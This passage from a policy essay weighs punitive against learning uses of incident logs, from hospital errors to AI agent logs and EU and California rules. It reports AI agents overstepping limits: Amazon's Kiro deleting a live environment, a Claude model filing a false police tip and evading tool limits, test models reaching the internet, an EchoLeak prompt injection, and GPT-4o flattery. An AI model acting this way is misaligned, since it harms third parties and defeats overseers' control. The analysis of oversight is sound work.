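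HHS wrote in 2016 that Congress had not meant to take away records that patients could obtain before the Act. By that standard, Jones may have lost little. Without the privilege, the hospital might never have written the 40 candid pages, and she would still have had only the eight-page report. The central empirical question is whether hospitals would write less without the privilege, and most of the answers are predictions. After *Charles*, for example, the American Medical Association's news service warned that exposing reports to lawsuits can stifle sharing (Parks, in *Court rules patient-safety info subject to litigation discovery*). Nine years later, the law firm Wilson Elser described providers joining patient safety organisations in increasing numbers. This suggests that the ruling did not wreck the scheme, although it is the firm's impression rather than a count, and a hospital can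 join and still write less.

### The nurse and the medicine cabinet

These cases were mostly about money and access to documents, but RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, faced prison. On 26 December 2017 she went to get the sedative Versed for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient who was anxious about a scan. Vaught typed "VE" into an automated medicine cabinet, which listed the drug under its generic name, midazolam. When Versed did not appear, she used an override that gave her access to more drugs, and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles used for breathing. She injected Murphey with it and left, and Murphey died the next day.

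The cabinet had automatically recorded the drug and the override, but the account of what Vaught was thinking came from her. She admitted the mistake as soon as a colleague showed her the vial, and later told state investigators that she had been distracted and had not checked the label properly. Prosecutors used both the cabinet's records and her statements, and argued that she had ignored a series of warnings, including one on the vial's cap that the drug was a paralysing agent.

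The cabinet's records could also support her defence. Vaught said that overrides were routine at Vanderbilt because of problems with a new records system, and that Murphey's care alone had needed at least 20 in three days (Brett Kelman, Kaiser Health News, 2022). That many overrides for a single patient suggest that the hospital had taught its staff to bypass a safeguard, though one viewed alone looks like carelessness. The prosecution needed only one entry from the records, but a safety department would want to study the whole pattern.

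Vanderbilt dismissed Vaught and reached a confidential settlement with Murphey's family. According to Kelman, the hospital did not report the error to regulators, although the law required it to, and its doctors did not mention the vecuronium to the medical examiner. The error became public only after an anonymous tip led to a federal inspection in late 2018. The case is a strong example for families who distrust confidential handling of errors, but the hospital's silence broke existing rules and did not depend on the 2005 Act.

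In March 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. It acquitted her of reckless homicide, and recklessness is the only category of conduct Marx would punish. She received three years' probation, and Vanderbilt faced no criminal charges.

The federal privilege would probably not have helped her. The cabinet's log was an ordinary record that existed separately from any evaluation system, and her interview with investigators was never part of one. The log would have identified her even if she had said nothing, so silence would not have hidden the error for long if anyone had looked. But with only the log, prosecutors could have said much less about her state of mind, so a nurse who reads about the case may reasonably conclude that talking is dangerous.

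### Did reporting fall?

The American Nurses Association warned on the day of the verdict that criminalising honest reports of mistakes would do harm, and many nurses said they would now hesitate before reporting. Evidence that reports actually fell is much harder to find. A simple count would be even less reliable than usual because the pandemic had left many hospitals short of experienced staff.

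A better test would compare staff reports with the medicine cabinets' logs from before and after March 2022, much as an airline can compare crew reports with flight data. Kentucky lawmakers did not wait for such evidence before giving health workers immunity, in 2024, from criminal prosecution for harm caused by errors in care, except in cases such as gross negligence or intentional misconduct.

Fear of punishment was common in hospitals long before the verdict. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, part of HHS, collects results from a survey that asks staff whether they agree that their mistakes are held against them, that a report feels like writing up the person instead of the problem, and that they worry mistakes go in their personnel file. In its 2012 report, covering 567,703 staff at 1,128 hospitals, an average of 44 per cent disagreed with these statements, and the rest agreed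 or were neutral. In 2018, with 382,834 staff at 630 hospitals, the average who disagreed was 47 per cent.

Hospitals choose whether to submit their results, so these averages may make the industry look better than it is. They also measure staff expectations rather than actual reporting. Still, the averages barely changed over six years in which the federal privilege was fully in force. That is unsurprising, because the questions are about how colleagues and managers respond to a mistake, and the Act does not stop managers from using protected records for discipline.

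## AI agent logs: who is judged by them and how people respond

A firm that runs an AI agent usually starts with a single log, whereas an American hospital can write one document for its regulator and another for its own analysis. The agent's log contains its instructions and actions, any reasoning the model wrote out, and the approvals people gave. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) suggests that brokers could store AI prompts and outputs "for accountability and troubleshooting", which comes close to naming both punitive use and learning use.

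### One session with a coding agent

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, consider how a coding agent might fail while adding Stripe payment processing to a web application. Suppose an engineer at an online shop gives an agent this task, and the agent fails in the following way.

The log starts with the system prompt, the standing instructions that apply to every session, followed by the engineer's request. Each entry includes the time, user and session IDs, and the model version. The log also stores the shop's code as the agent reads it, and the reasoning trace, in which the model writes out a plan before acting. The agent overlooks an existing payment page and plans to build another. It edits 14 files and runs the shop's tests. The scaffolding, the ordinary code connecting the model to its tools, returns only the last 50 lines of the test results, which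 cuts off a warning about the duplicate page.

At 4.42 pm an AI agent asks for permission to publish 600 changed lines of code to the live site. An engineer clicks "approve" four seconds later. The agent publishes them using the engineer's credentials, and overnight the site charges 300 customers twice.

Ezell and colleagues recommend storing the inputs and outputs of every component, and recording how the agent gained access to each tool and the tool's state before, during and after its use. Here, the stored inputs and outputs would show an investigator that the warning reached the scaffolding but not the model. Changing a line of code would fix this, but a different remedy would be needed if the model had received the warning but not acted on it.

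The approval is harder to interpret. The engineer could not have read 600 lines in four seconds, but may have followed the changes in another window as the agent made them. The log records the click but not whether the engineer had read the changes, much as the flight recorder at Sydney captured the height of the flare but not the reason for it. The reasoning trace is also imperfect evidence, because what a model writes does not always match the process that produced its action.

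### Three parties in one log

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an early paper on the subject, pointed out that activity logs let investigators connect an agent's behaviour to specific choices by its user. At the online shop, that user is the engineer. An employer looking for someone to discipline needs only the two log lines that show the agent's request for approval and the engineer's click. The engineer also wrote the original request and could have mentioned the existing payment page in it.

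The firm running the agent let it use credentials for the live site and required only one person's approval. A manager can judge the engineer after reading a single session, but an investigator has to read many to judge the firm's share of the blame. Suppose the engineer had to answer 90 approval requests that day, and colleagues usually approved theirs in about five seconds. The engineer would then not be to blame under Reason's substitution test, because a replacement would probably have approved the request just as fast. As with the overrides at Vanderbilt, the whole pattern matters more than one entry.

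The developer built the model that missed the page, and perhaps also the scaffolding that cut off the warning. Session logs don't show the causes of some developer mistakes. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company suspected that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had together caused harm. A user's log would contain the flattery, but finding the cause required knowing how OpenAI had trained the model.

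So the evidence against a developer is mostly in documents that the developer controls, while the evidence against an employee is in the employer's own files. This makes the employee the easiest of the three to blame, even if everyone acts in good faith. Outsiders also have trouble finding out why an agent failed. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract confidential data by hiding instructions in an email. Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues say the public advisories describe what happened but omit information that would show how and why the agent followed the instructions. The model may have treated the hidden text as a request from the user, or classified it as something else and followed it anyway. An engineer facing discipline over a similar failure might be unable to get the records needed for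 a defence.

### What firms have to keep

Under the EU's AI Act, only "high-risk" systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, an annotated copy of the law, this duty begins on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to these dates, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

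The Act makes two of the three parties responsible for keeping the logs. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* sets out the duty of providers, the companies that develop a system, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duty of deployers, the organisations that use it. Each must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly data protection laws, require otherwise. A small firm that rents an agent may leave most of the log with the vendor, in which case the firm's duty covers only the part it controls.

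An ordinary coding agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, so these articles probably wouldn't prevent the online shop from deleting its log the morning after the double charges.

Where the Act does apply, good evidence of supervision is also evidence against named people. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* notes that logs of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, must identify the people who verified the results. Deployers must also assign human oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a guide from a privacy professionals' association, warns small firms that an organisational chart does not prove they have done so, and tells them to have a named reviewer, a defined trigger for intervention, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. An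 inspector needs this evidence to tell whether the oversight is real. But the Act's articles on logging do not require anything like the agreements that European airlines sign with their pilots.

FINRA has been less definite. It defines agents as systems that complete tasks autonomously on a user's behalf, and warns that they may act without human approval or beyond the authority the user meant to give. It suggests that brokers consider where to put a "human in the loop" and how to track an agent's actions and decisions. These suggestions are not binding, but existing rules on supervision and record-keeping apply to AI as they do to any other tool.

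In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA executive Ruppert later described six kinds of agent that brokers were starting to explore, including some that execute trades and some that watch for market manipulation. He added that the description created no new requirements. In July 2026, Duane Morris' *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* still found no formal guidance and reported that the largest brokers were going ahead on terms they set themselves. Morgan Stanley, for example, planned to test digital assistants that talk to wealthy clients at any hour, but said that human oversight would be constant and that agents would have no autonomy over portfolio decisions.

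Existing rules could already make a broker's log risky for the person supervising the agent. FINRA has found that some firms reviewed trade surveillance alerts late and that some did not document what their reviews found. If an agent sorts the alerts and a supervisor approves its conclusions, the log may show how long the supervisor spent on each one. FINRA also warns that an agent's long chains of reasoning can make its results hard to trace or explain. An examiner may therefore find it much easier to establish who approved a decision than why the agent recommended it, which again directs attention to the supervisor.

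### An outage at Amazon

In December 2025, a system that Amazon Web Services customers use to manage their costs failed for 13 hours, mainly in China. Two months later the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to the system. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Kiro determined that it needed to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage tied to AI coding assistant's mistake* (2026) adds that the agent normally needed approval from two people, but this time it had inherited elevated permissions from the engineer operating it, and a configuration error gave it wider access than intended.

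An Amazon spokesperson blamed the outage on "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. The company called the AI tool's involvement a coincidence and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual change. It also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

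Both accounts involve an agent with more access than it should have had. They differ mainly in how they describe the failure, as Dekker would expect. "User error" suggests a careless engineer, but if the engineer's permissions were broader than expected, a person or a system had granted them, and the company was responsible for checking. One could also ask why the agent treated deletion as a reasonable repair.

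Amazon employed the engineer, ran the agent and had developed Kiro, which it also offers to customers. Blaming the user protected that product, so Amazon had the kind of stake in the outcome that worries Dekker. Amazon may still have been right, because a person with the same permissions could have deleted the same environment, and tighter access controls would have stopped either the person or the agent.

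The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* reports that several employees described a second incident involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. A senior employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening, and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". If so, both the engineers and the managers who decided how much checking to require could have foreseen them.

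Amazon blamed someone in a press statement, which is different from punishing them, and it also wrote an internal postmortem, a document normally meant for learning. The case is better evidence of how quickly a dispute over what an agent did becomes a dispute over what a person did than of what happens to logs when employers use them for discipline. Still, an engineer who read the statement could conclude that the company would describe the next failure the same way.

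### Logged in July, noticed in September

During a test late on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a message to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, claiming to recall someone near the scene who matched the description. There was no such witness. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached homicide investigators.

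Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Of the 81 days between the tip and the notice to police, 72 passed before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. A penalty for slow notification would have affected only the remaining nine. If the deadline runs from discovery, such a penalty also gives a company some reason to look less carefully for incidents.

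Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) two days after telling the police. Besides submitting sensitive forms, Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said these cases had minimal real-world impact. It left out the organisations' names, partly because they asked it to, and gave less detail than usual to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

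The city's complaint was reasonable, because a false tip can waste detectives' time and the police could not guard against something they didn't know about. But the criticism fell on a company that had searched its own records and published what it found, while companies that never search avoid criticism until an outsider notices a problem.

An earlier inquiry shows how hard it can be to find incidents in logs. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. They had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts, the logs of individual sessions, found three incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access and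 contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff found this set in August while gathering material for METR, a group that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, or about 2 per cent. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The January incident had been on file for about seven months before anyone recognised it. Automatic logs record incidents without anyone having to report them, but somebody still has to decide what to search for. The misconfiguration was also a cause, since without it the model's actions would have stayed inside the test.

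### Hidden use, inflated use and short retention

There is little direct evidence on how people change their behaviour when an employer can use an agent's logs to punish them. Ezell and colleagues work out what an investigator would need, but do not test whether staff behave differently when that material can get them dismissed. FINRA has described how brokers use agents, but not how their employees react to being logged. For now, the arguments for and against using logs to punish people are based on a few incidents, the incentives involved and what happened in other industries.

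Staff can avoid being logged by using an AI tool that their employer doesn't record, much as bankers used WhatsApp to avoid recorded channels. The employer then has no log to learn from. If an employee pastes a client's details into a free chatbot, the chatbot's provider may also hold a record that the employer can't control. Duane Morris warns that such services may keep conversations and use them to train future models.

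Some employers, by contrast, want to see more AI use. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, a reposted news report, says that Amazon set a target for 80 per cent of its developers to use AI for coding, though some employees doubted that the tools were much use for most of their work. A developer with such doubts could meet the target by giving an agent a trivial task and doing the real work by hand. The log would then overstate how much the firm depends on its agents, and the extra easy sessions would make the agents look safer than they are. The report does not say that anyone at Amazon did this. The target still puts engineers in an awkward position, because the company wants them to use agents more but may blame them for a failure.

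A firm can also keep its logs for less time. Agents' actions have begun to lead to lawsuits. ABC News mentions one against OpenAI over claims that its agents entered the systems of the AI company Hugging Face without permission. Each side in an American civil case can demand relevant records from the other, so a firm that expects to be sued over an agent has a motive to delete logs early, as long as it does so routinely and before a dispute arises. Firms also have innocent motives for deleting logs early, since logs can contain private information and are expensive to store.

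In 2025 Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. Any of these terms might be sensible for privacy, so a short retention period does not prove that a firm fears what its logs would show, but it does limit what anyone can learn from them. A 30-day schedule would have deleted the record of an event like the Philadelphia tip six weeks before the event was discovered. Ezell and colleagues suggest a standard period that a firm can extend if something needs investigating, with longer storage where incidents are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent has access to a user's accounts.

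### When punishment would do better

Some arithmetic helps to show how much concealment a firm could tolerate before punishment did more harm than good. The numbers are invented. Suppose a team that supervises agents has 20 lapses a year when nobody faces a penalty. A share *r* of the lapses becomes known, and each known lapse leads to a repair that prevents, on average, half a recurrence. The threat of punishment deters a share *d* of lapses from happening at all. The remaining harm, counted in lapses, is:

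harm = 20 × (1 − *d*) × (1 − 0.5*r*)

Without penalties, *d* is zero. If 60 per cent of lapses become known, the firm learns of 12, prevents six recurrences and is left with a harm of 14. Punishment is better only if it reduces the harm to less than 14.

Suppose penalties deter a quarter of the 20 lapses, leaving 15. The firm then has to prevent only one recurrence to get back to 14, which it can do by learning of two of the 15 lapses. Punishment could therefore still result in fewer lapses even if staff hid most of their mistakes. If penalties deter only a tenth, 18 lapses remain, and the firm has to learn of eight of them to get back to 14.

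| Share of lapses deterred (*d*) | Lapses that still happen | Known lapses needed to match a harm of 14 | Break-even *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 |
| 0.10 | 18 | 8 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 15 | 2 | 0.13 |
| 0.30 | 14 | 0 | 0 |

Once penalties deter 30 per cent of lapses, a firm that punishes does at least as well as one that does not, even if the punishing firm learns nothing. Most just-culture writers would expect punishment to do worse. How many lapses penalties deter depends on the kind of lapse. A penalty may well change the behaviour of an engineer who chooses to approve 600 lines without looking at them. But *d*, the share of lapses deterred, is probably close to zero when an engineer reads all 600 lines and misses the faulty one, because missing it was not a choice.

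In the model, every lapse also does equal harm and every repair works equally well. But a single deleted database could do more harm than many small errors combined, so a firm might reasonably accept less reporting of minor lapses in exchange for slightly more caution before irreversible actions.

### What automatic logging leaves open

Automatic logging strengthens the case for enforcement, because nobody has to report that they clicked "approve". If *r*, the share of lapses a firm learns of, stays at 0.6 while penalties deter a tenth of lapses, harm falls from 14 to 12.6. But better logs also help a firm that doesn't punish. If such a firm learns of 90 per cent of its lapses, its harm is 11, and a firm whose penalties deter a tenth of lapses would need an *r* above 0.78 to do better.

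The larger difficulty is that people can change what the log contains without reducing the number of entries. If an employer penalises approvals given in under ten seconds, many engineers will soon take 12 seconds. Some will use the time to read, and others will just wait. Truckers' logs had a similar weakness whenever the truck was parked. Ezell and colleagues note that training an AI model against its own records can also make those records less informative.

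Moving work to unlogged tools is worse, because it makes punishment look successful. Suppose penalties deter nobody, but staff shift five of the 20 lapses to tools the firm does not record. The log now contains 15 lapses, and a manager would conclude that punishment had deterred a quarter of lapses. If the firm learns of 60 per cent of those 15, it prevents 4.5 recurrences and would put its remaining harm at 10.5. With the five unlogged lapses included, the true figure is 15.5, up from 14 before the firm punished anyone.

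A firm may also know that a lapse happened without finding out why. In the double-charging case, the log would show a four-second approval whatever the engineer said afterwards. But to repair the right thing, the firm might need the engineer to explain that requests arrived every few minutes, or that the approval window displayed only file names. An engineer who expects dismissal may say only that it won't happen again. Suppose penalties deter a tenth of lapses and the log reveals 90 per cent of the rest. The firm must still prevent about one recurrence for every four lapses it knows about to match a harm of 14. If poor explanations push the figure lower, the firm would have done better without penalties.

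A firm could measure some of this directly by planting harmless faults in a few of the changes it sends for approval, blocking those changes from reaching the live site, and introducing penalties in only some teams for approving changes unread. If the teams facing penalties take longer and catch more of the planted faults, the threat has improved supervision. Longer review times with no increase in faults caught would mean the threat has changed only what the log records. The firm would also need to monitor its network traffic to outside AI services, since a team could improve its score by sending its riskiest work there.

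## Rules that would let agent logs serve both purposes

A firm can find out whether penalties make its staff more careful by planting faults. It must still decide, before a real failure, who may read the log afterwards and what they may do with it.

Suppose a furniture retailer's AI agent is clearing out old files to cut the storage bill. The agent asks a technician for permission to delete a database. The technician approves, and two seconds later the agent deletes it. The database held current customers' details. Engineers restore it from the previous night's backup but lose a day of orders.

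The log contains the request, the approval, the delete command and the time of each. The technician also knows that a handover note from another team had described the database as a retired copy, and remembers skipping the fresh backup that the firm requires before any deletion. Most of the team skip it too, because it takes 40 minutes. The backup system's records would show that nobody made a copy, but not why, and nobody would look for the handover note unless the technician mentioned it.

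Automatic monitoring often fails to detect incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3 per cent of incidents and automatic monitors caught the rest. A firm therefore has reason to want its staff's accounts as well as its logs.

### One deletion under three sets of rules

A rule of full enforcement access lets managers, regulators and courts use the log against anyone it names, while a learning-only rule lets nobody do so. A conditional rule protects a technician who reports promptly, but not one who acts deliberately, keeps repeating a lapse or tampers with the log.

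| | Full enforcement access | Learning use only | Conditional protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the technician's name | Managers, and any regulator or court that obtains the log | An independent investigator | An independent investigator, and managers if the technician loses protection |
| What the technician risks | Dismissal, possibly a lawsuit | Extra training | Extra training after a prompt report; discipline for silence, tampering, repetition or a deliberate act |
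| What the firm risks | Fines and lawsuits, with its own log as evidence | The cost of repairs and lost customers | A small penalty after prompt disclosure and repair, a large one for concealment |
| What honest logging gains them | A defence, if the log happens to contain one | Better repairs | Protection for the technician, a lower penalty for the firm |

With full enforcement access, a manager can identify the technician in minutes, customers have strong evidence for a claim, and anyone who approves requests unread has a reason to stop. But the technician's safest course is to admit to misreading the database's name and say nothing about the skipped backup. Such a quick confession, of the kind Dekker and Laursen heard about, leaves the 40-minute backup unchanged. The firm may become less candid too. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose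 AI*, point to research suggesting that firms deliberately keep less documentation when they fear it will end up in a lawsuit.

If the firm can use the log only for learning, the technician can safely mention both facts, and the firm can correct the note and speed up the backup. Older safety-critical industries often work this way. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) describes companies whose safety departments are entirely separate from operations, and notes that in aviation nobody may use information from a major accident investigation to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. But the same rule would also protect a technician who deleted the database in anger after a pay dispute, and the managers who put up with a 40-minute backup for years. Customers might never learn why their orders disappeared.

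Under the conditional scheme, the technician might have 48 hours to report, as pilots at Shanghai Airlines did. The log will show the deletion anyway, so the technician gains nothing by staying silent, and mentioning the handover note does no harm. But the technician knowingly broke a rule by skipping the backup. If the scheme excludes every deliberate act, the technician has the same reason to leave that shortcut out of the report as the hospital worker in Marx's example.

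The exclusion therefore has to be narrower than "deliberate". SKYbrary's *Just Culture Manifesto* gives substance abuse, gross negligence, intent to harm and sabotage as examples of criminally relevant behaviour, and a firm could use a similar list. A shortcut that most of the team takes would then call for coaching, as Marx recommends, and for a faster backup. It would also be fairer if the exclusion for repeated lapses counted only repeats that happen after the firm has dealt with the cause. If the firm has done nothing about the backup, a technician who skips it again is still responding to the same 40-minute wait.

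### What to penalise, and whom

A conditional scheme fails if altering the log is cheaper than admitting the lapse. Suppose the penalty for a recorded lapse is *L*, the extra penalty for altering the log is *M*, and the chance that someone detects the alteration is *p*. Detection exposes the lapse as well, so a person who alters the log expects to pay *p* × (*M* + *L*), while a person who leaves it alone pays *L*. Altering the log doesn't pay if:

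*M* > *L* × (1 − *p*) / *p*

Leniency towards recorded lapses makes it much easier to deter people from falsifying the record. If investigators detect one alteration in four and the penalty for a lapse is £10,000, the extra penalty for tampering has to exceed £30,000, which few technicians could pay. If the penalty for a lapse is £1,000, an extra penalty above £3,000 is enough. If a promptly reported lapse carries no penalty, even a small penalty for tampering will do.

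Better detection has the same effect. For example, the AI provider can attach a cryptographic signature to the agent's actions, so that anyone can tell if a firm later changes the record. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found that two of the four large AI providers he examined already offered the basic signing technology. A second assessor thought that a complete system, linking each action to its details and to the model's reasoning, was still some way off. The technician's click comes from the retailer's own software, so the retailer would have to sign that part itself. A signature also can't reveal work that someone did with an unlogged tool.

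Logs can go missing innocently, for example when a disk fills up, so the heavy penalty should apply only to people who knowingly alter or delete something. The firm should answer for failing to keep its logging working. Exemptions also need close attention. Several American states once excused companies from reporting data breaches if the stolen data was encrypted. According to research that Wei and Heim describe, companies kept quiet even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw consumer complaints about data breaches fall by 13.1 per cent. An exemption for logs that a firm deletes "routinely" would invite similar behaviour.

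Some AI laws already treat interference with evidence as a separate matter. According to the law firm Freshfields, the EU's AI Act requires a company that provides a high-risk system to tell the authorities about a serious incident before altering the system in a way that could affect the search for causes. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, allows civil penalties of up to $1 million for violations by large developers, including failure to report a critical safety incident.

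There is a good case for holding the firm, rather than the technician, responsible for most lapses. The retailer gave the agent permission to delete live data, and only the retailer can change that. Imposing duties on firms can also change how they behave. Wei and Heim also cite a finding that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1 per cent on average, possibly because the laws deterred unsafe practices.

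But a firm can pass its penalty on to the technician by dismissing them. It may even expect a smaller penalty for doing so, much as American banks could lower their fines by investigating their own staff's phones. A rule that penalises firms therefore needs to be paired with a rule against retaliation, and regulators should give no discount for discipline that breaks it. Individuals should still be penalised for some lapses. Once the firm has fixed the permissions and the backup, a technician who approves every request without looking is making a choice that fining the employer may not change.

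### Who keeps the name, and for how long

An airline's gatekeeper can be a pilots' representative, but most firms that use AI agents have nobody in a similar role. An outside body could be the gatekeeper instead, as in the reporting scheme that NASA runs for the FAA. NASA does not regulate airlines, and it removes names from the reports. According to Wei and Heim, the scheme has received more than two million reports since 1975.

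Independence alone cannot explain aviation's success. The American railway regulator set up a similar scheme, also run by NASA and just as independent, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim attribute some of aviation's success to the FAA's decision to involve airlines and other interested parties early in the design.

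For the retailer, the outside body could hold the key that links code numbers in the log to employees. It would interview the technician and tell the firm about the handover note and the backup, so the firm would still have the facts it needs to recover the database. It would release the technician's name only if one of the exclusions applied. A small retailer could hardly afford its own investigator, so an insurer, trade association or public agency would probably have to pay for one to serve many firms.

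The scheme could also split the record in two. An enforcement copy would contain the commands, times, permissions and approvals, with code numbers instead of names. A learning copy would contain the interview and the analysis. As with hospital records, it is safest to keep the two separate from the start. Separation also helps the retailer's customers, who could use the enforcement copy, rather than the technician's confession, to prove that the firm let an agent delete live data without a fresh backup.

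However, keeping two copies cannot hide a fact that appears in both. The enforcement copy will still show that someone approved the deletion, and a court could order the firm to say who. The learning copy can protect the explanation, which the firm would probably not have without the promise.

The rule on repeated lapses limits how soon the firm can delete names. If a technician loses protection after a second lapse within 12 months, somebody must be able to link the lapses for at least that long. Removing identities after six months, as the European airline forum suggests, would make that impossible unless the outside body kept its own count under a code number. The de-identified record should last much longer. Even the AI Act's six-month minimum would have been too short to guarantee that Anthropic still had the record of its January incident. An employee may also want the log kept for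 a long time, since it could prove that the agent had misdescribed what it was about to delete.

### What researchers and lawmakers have proposed

Wei and Heim examined incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, dams and rail. They found that systems designed for both learning and accountability are rare, because the two aims tend to require opposite choices. People will not volunteer reports to a regulator that may fine them for the contents. For AI, they suggest that lawmakers who want both may need to create several systems, each with one aim. In the industries they studied, the law usually requires companies to report severe harm, while reporting tends to be voluntary for near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.

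This counts somewhat against a conditional scheme, which pursues both aims under one set of rules. But a rare kind of scheme can still work, and reporting rose under conditional schemes among both Danish controllers and Shanghai pilots. The study also describes how systems work and does not measure which kind prevents more accidents, and Wei and Heim do not claim to have weighed the costs of AI incident reporting against its benefits.

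They also advise lawmakers to settle in advance whether courts can obtain incident reports. In a survey they cite, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if the law shielded the report from lawsuits. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than a change in reporting, but the survey suggests that many doctors consider the risk of a lawsuit when deciding whether to report.

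Michael Chatzipanagiotis made a similar argument about the EU in a law journal in 2026. As Ansari summarises it, he would improve the AI Act's incident reporting by separating it from liability, as aviation does, and by setting up independent authorities to investigate. Ansari adds that if the same organisation operates, regulates and investigates, reports tend to be suppressed or used for political ends.

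The AI Act does not separate the roles in this way. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national regulators within two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other cases. The European Commission lists both early detection of risks and accountability among the article's aims. A regulator that uses a report to learn may therefore also have to decide whether to punish the company that sent it.

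The Act softens this conflict. Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Under Article 99, authorities setting a fine are to consider whether the company itself reported the violation. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report to the EU's AI Office, and the Commission has made clear that such a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That reassurance is weaker than Danish immunity, because a report can contain damaging facts without admitting fault.

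California's SB 53 keeps incident reports from the public but lets them reach officials who could act on them. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. CalMatters notes that journalists cannot obtain the reports through the state's public records law. According to the text published by Counsel Stack, officials can pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first seriously consider trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security.

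In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), a panel of experts that the governor had asked for advice, wanted stronger incentives to report. They pointed out that people often fail to report even when the law requires it, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. They thought reporting would work better where companies and regulators share an interest in the risk, or alongside safe harbours, which shield those who report from certain penalties. They also suggested requiring reports from developers, inviting them from users, and letting agencies share anonymised findings with the rest of the industry. The Office of Emergency Services must report to the legislature every year from 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*), and its reports may provide the first evidence of how much California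 learns.

Probably none of these laws would help the technician. The retailer's agent is probably not high-risk under the AI Act. SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, and its definition of a critical safety incident covers only death, injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes such a catastrophe more likely. New York's RAISE Act adopted the same definition, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

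The EU's definition also leaves out near misses. If the retailer had recovered every order, there might have been no harm to report under any definition, but the handover note would have been just as wrong. Most of the information is in near misses. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting AI near misses. So for ordinary agent failures, the rules that matter most to employees will be their employer's own rules and employment law.

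### Works agreements in Germany

German employees can negotiate such rules through a works council, which staff elect. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a say over technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Software that logs which employee approved which action normally counts, even if the employer bought it for another purpose. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides.

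The result is a works agreement, which binds the employer directly. An agreement covering an AI tool can let the firm use logs for security and troubleshooting but not to monitor individual employees. It can also say who may look up a name, whether a works council member must be present, and when the firm must delete the data. These terms resemble an airline's agreement with its pilots. A blanket ban on monitoring would come close to limiting the logs to learning, while an exception for suspected sabotage would make that limit conditional.

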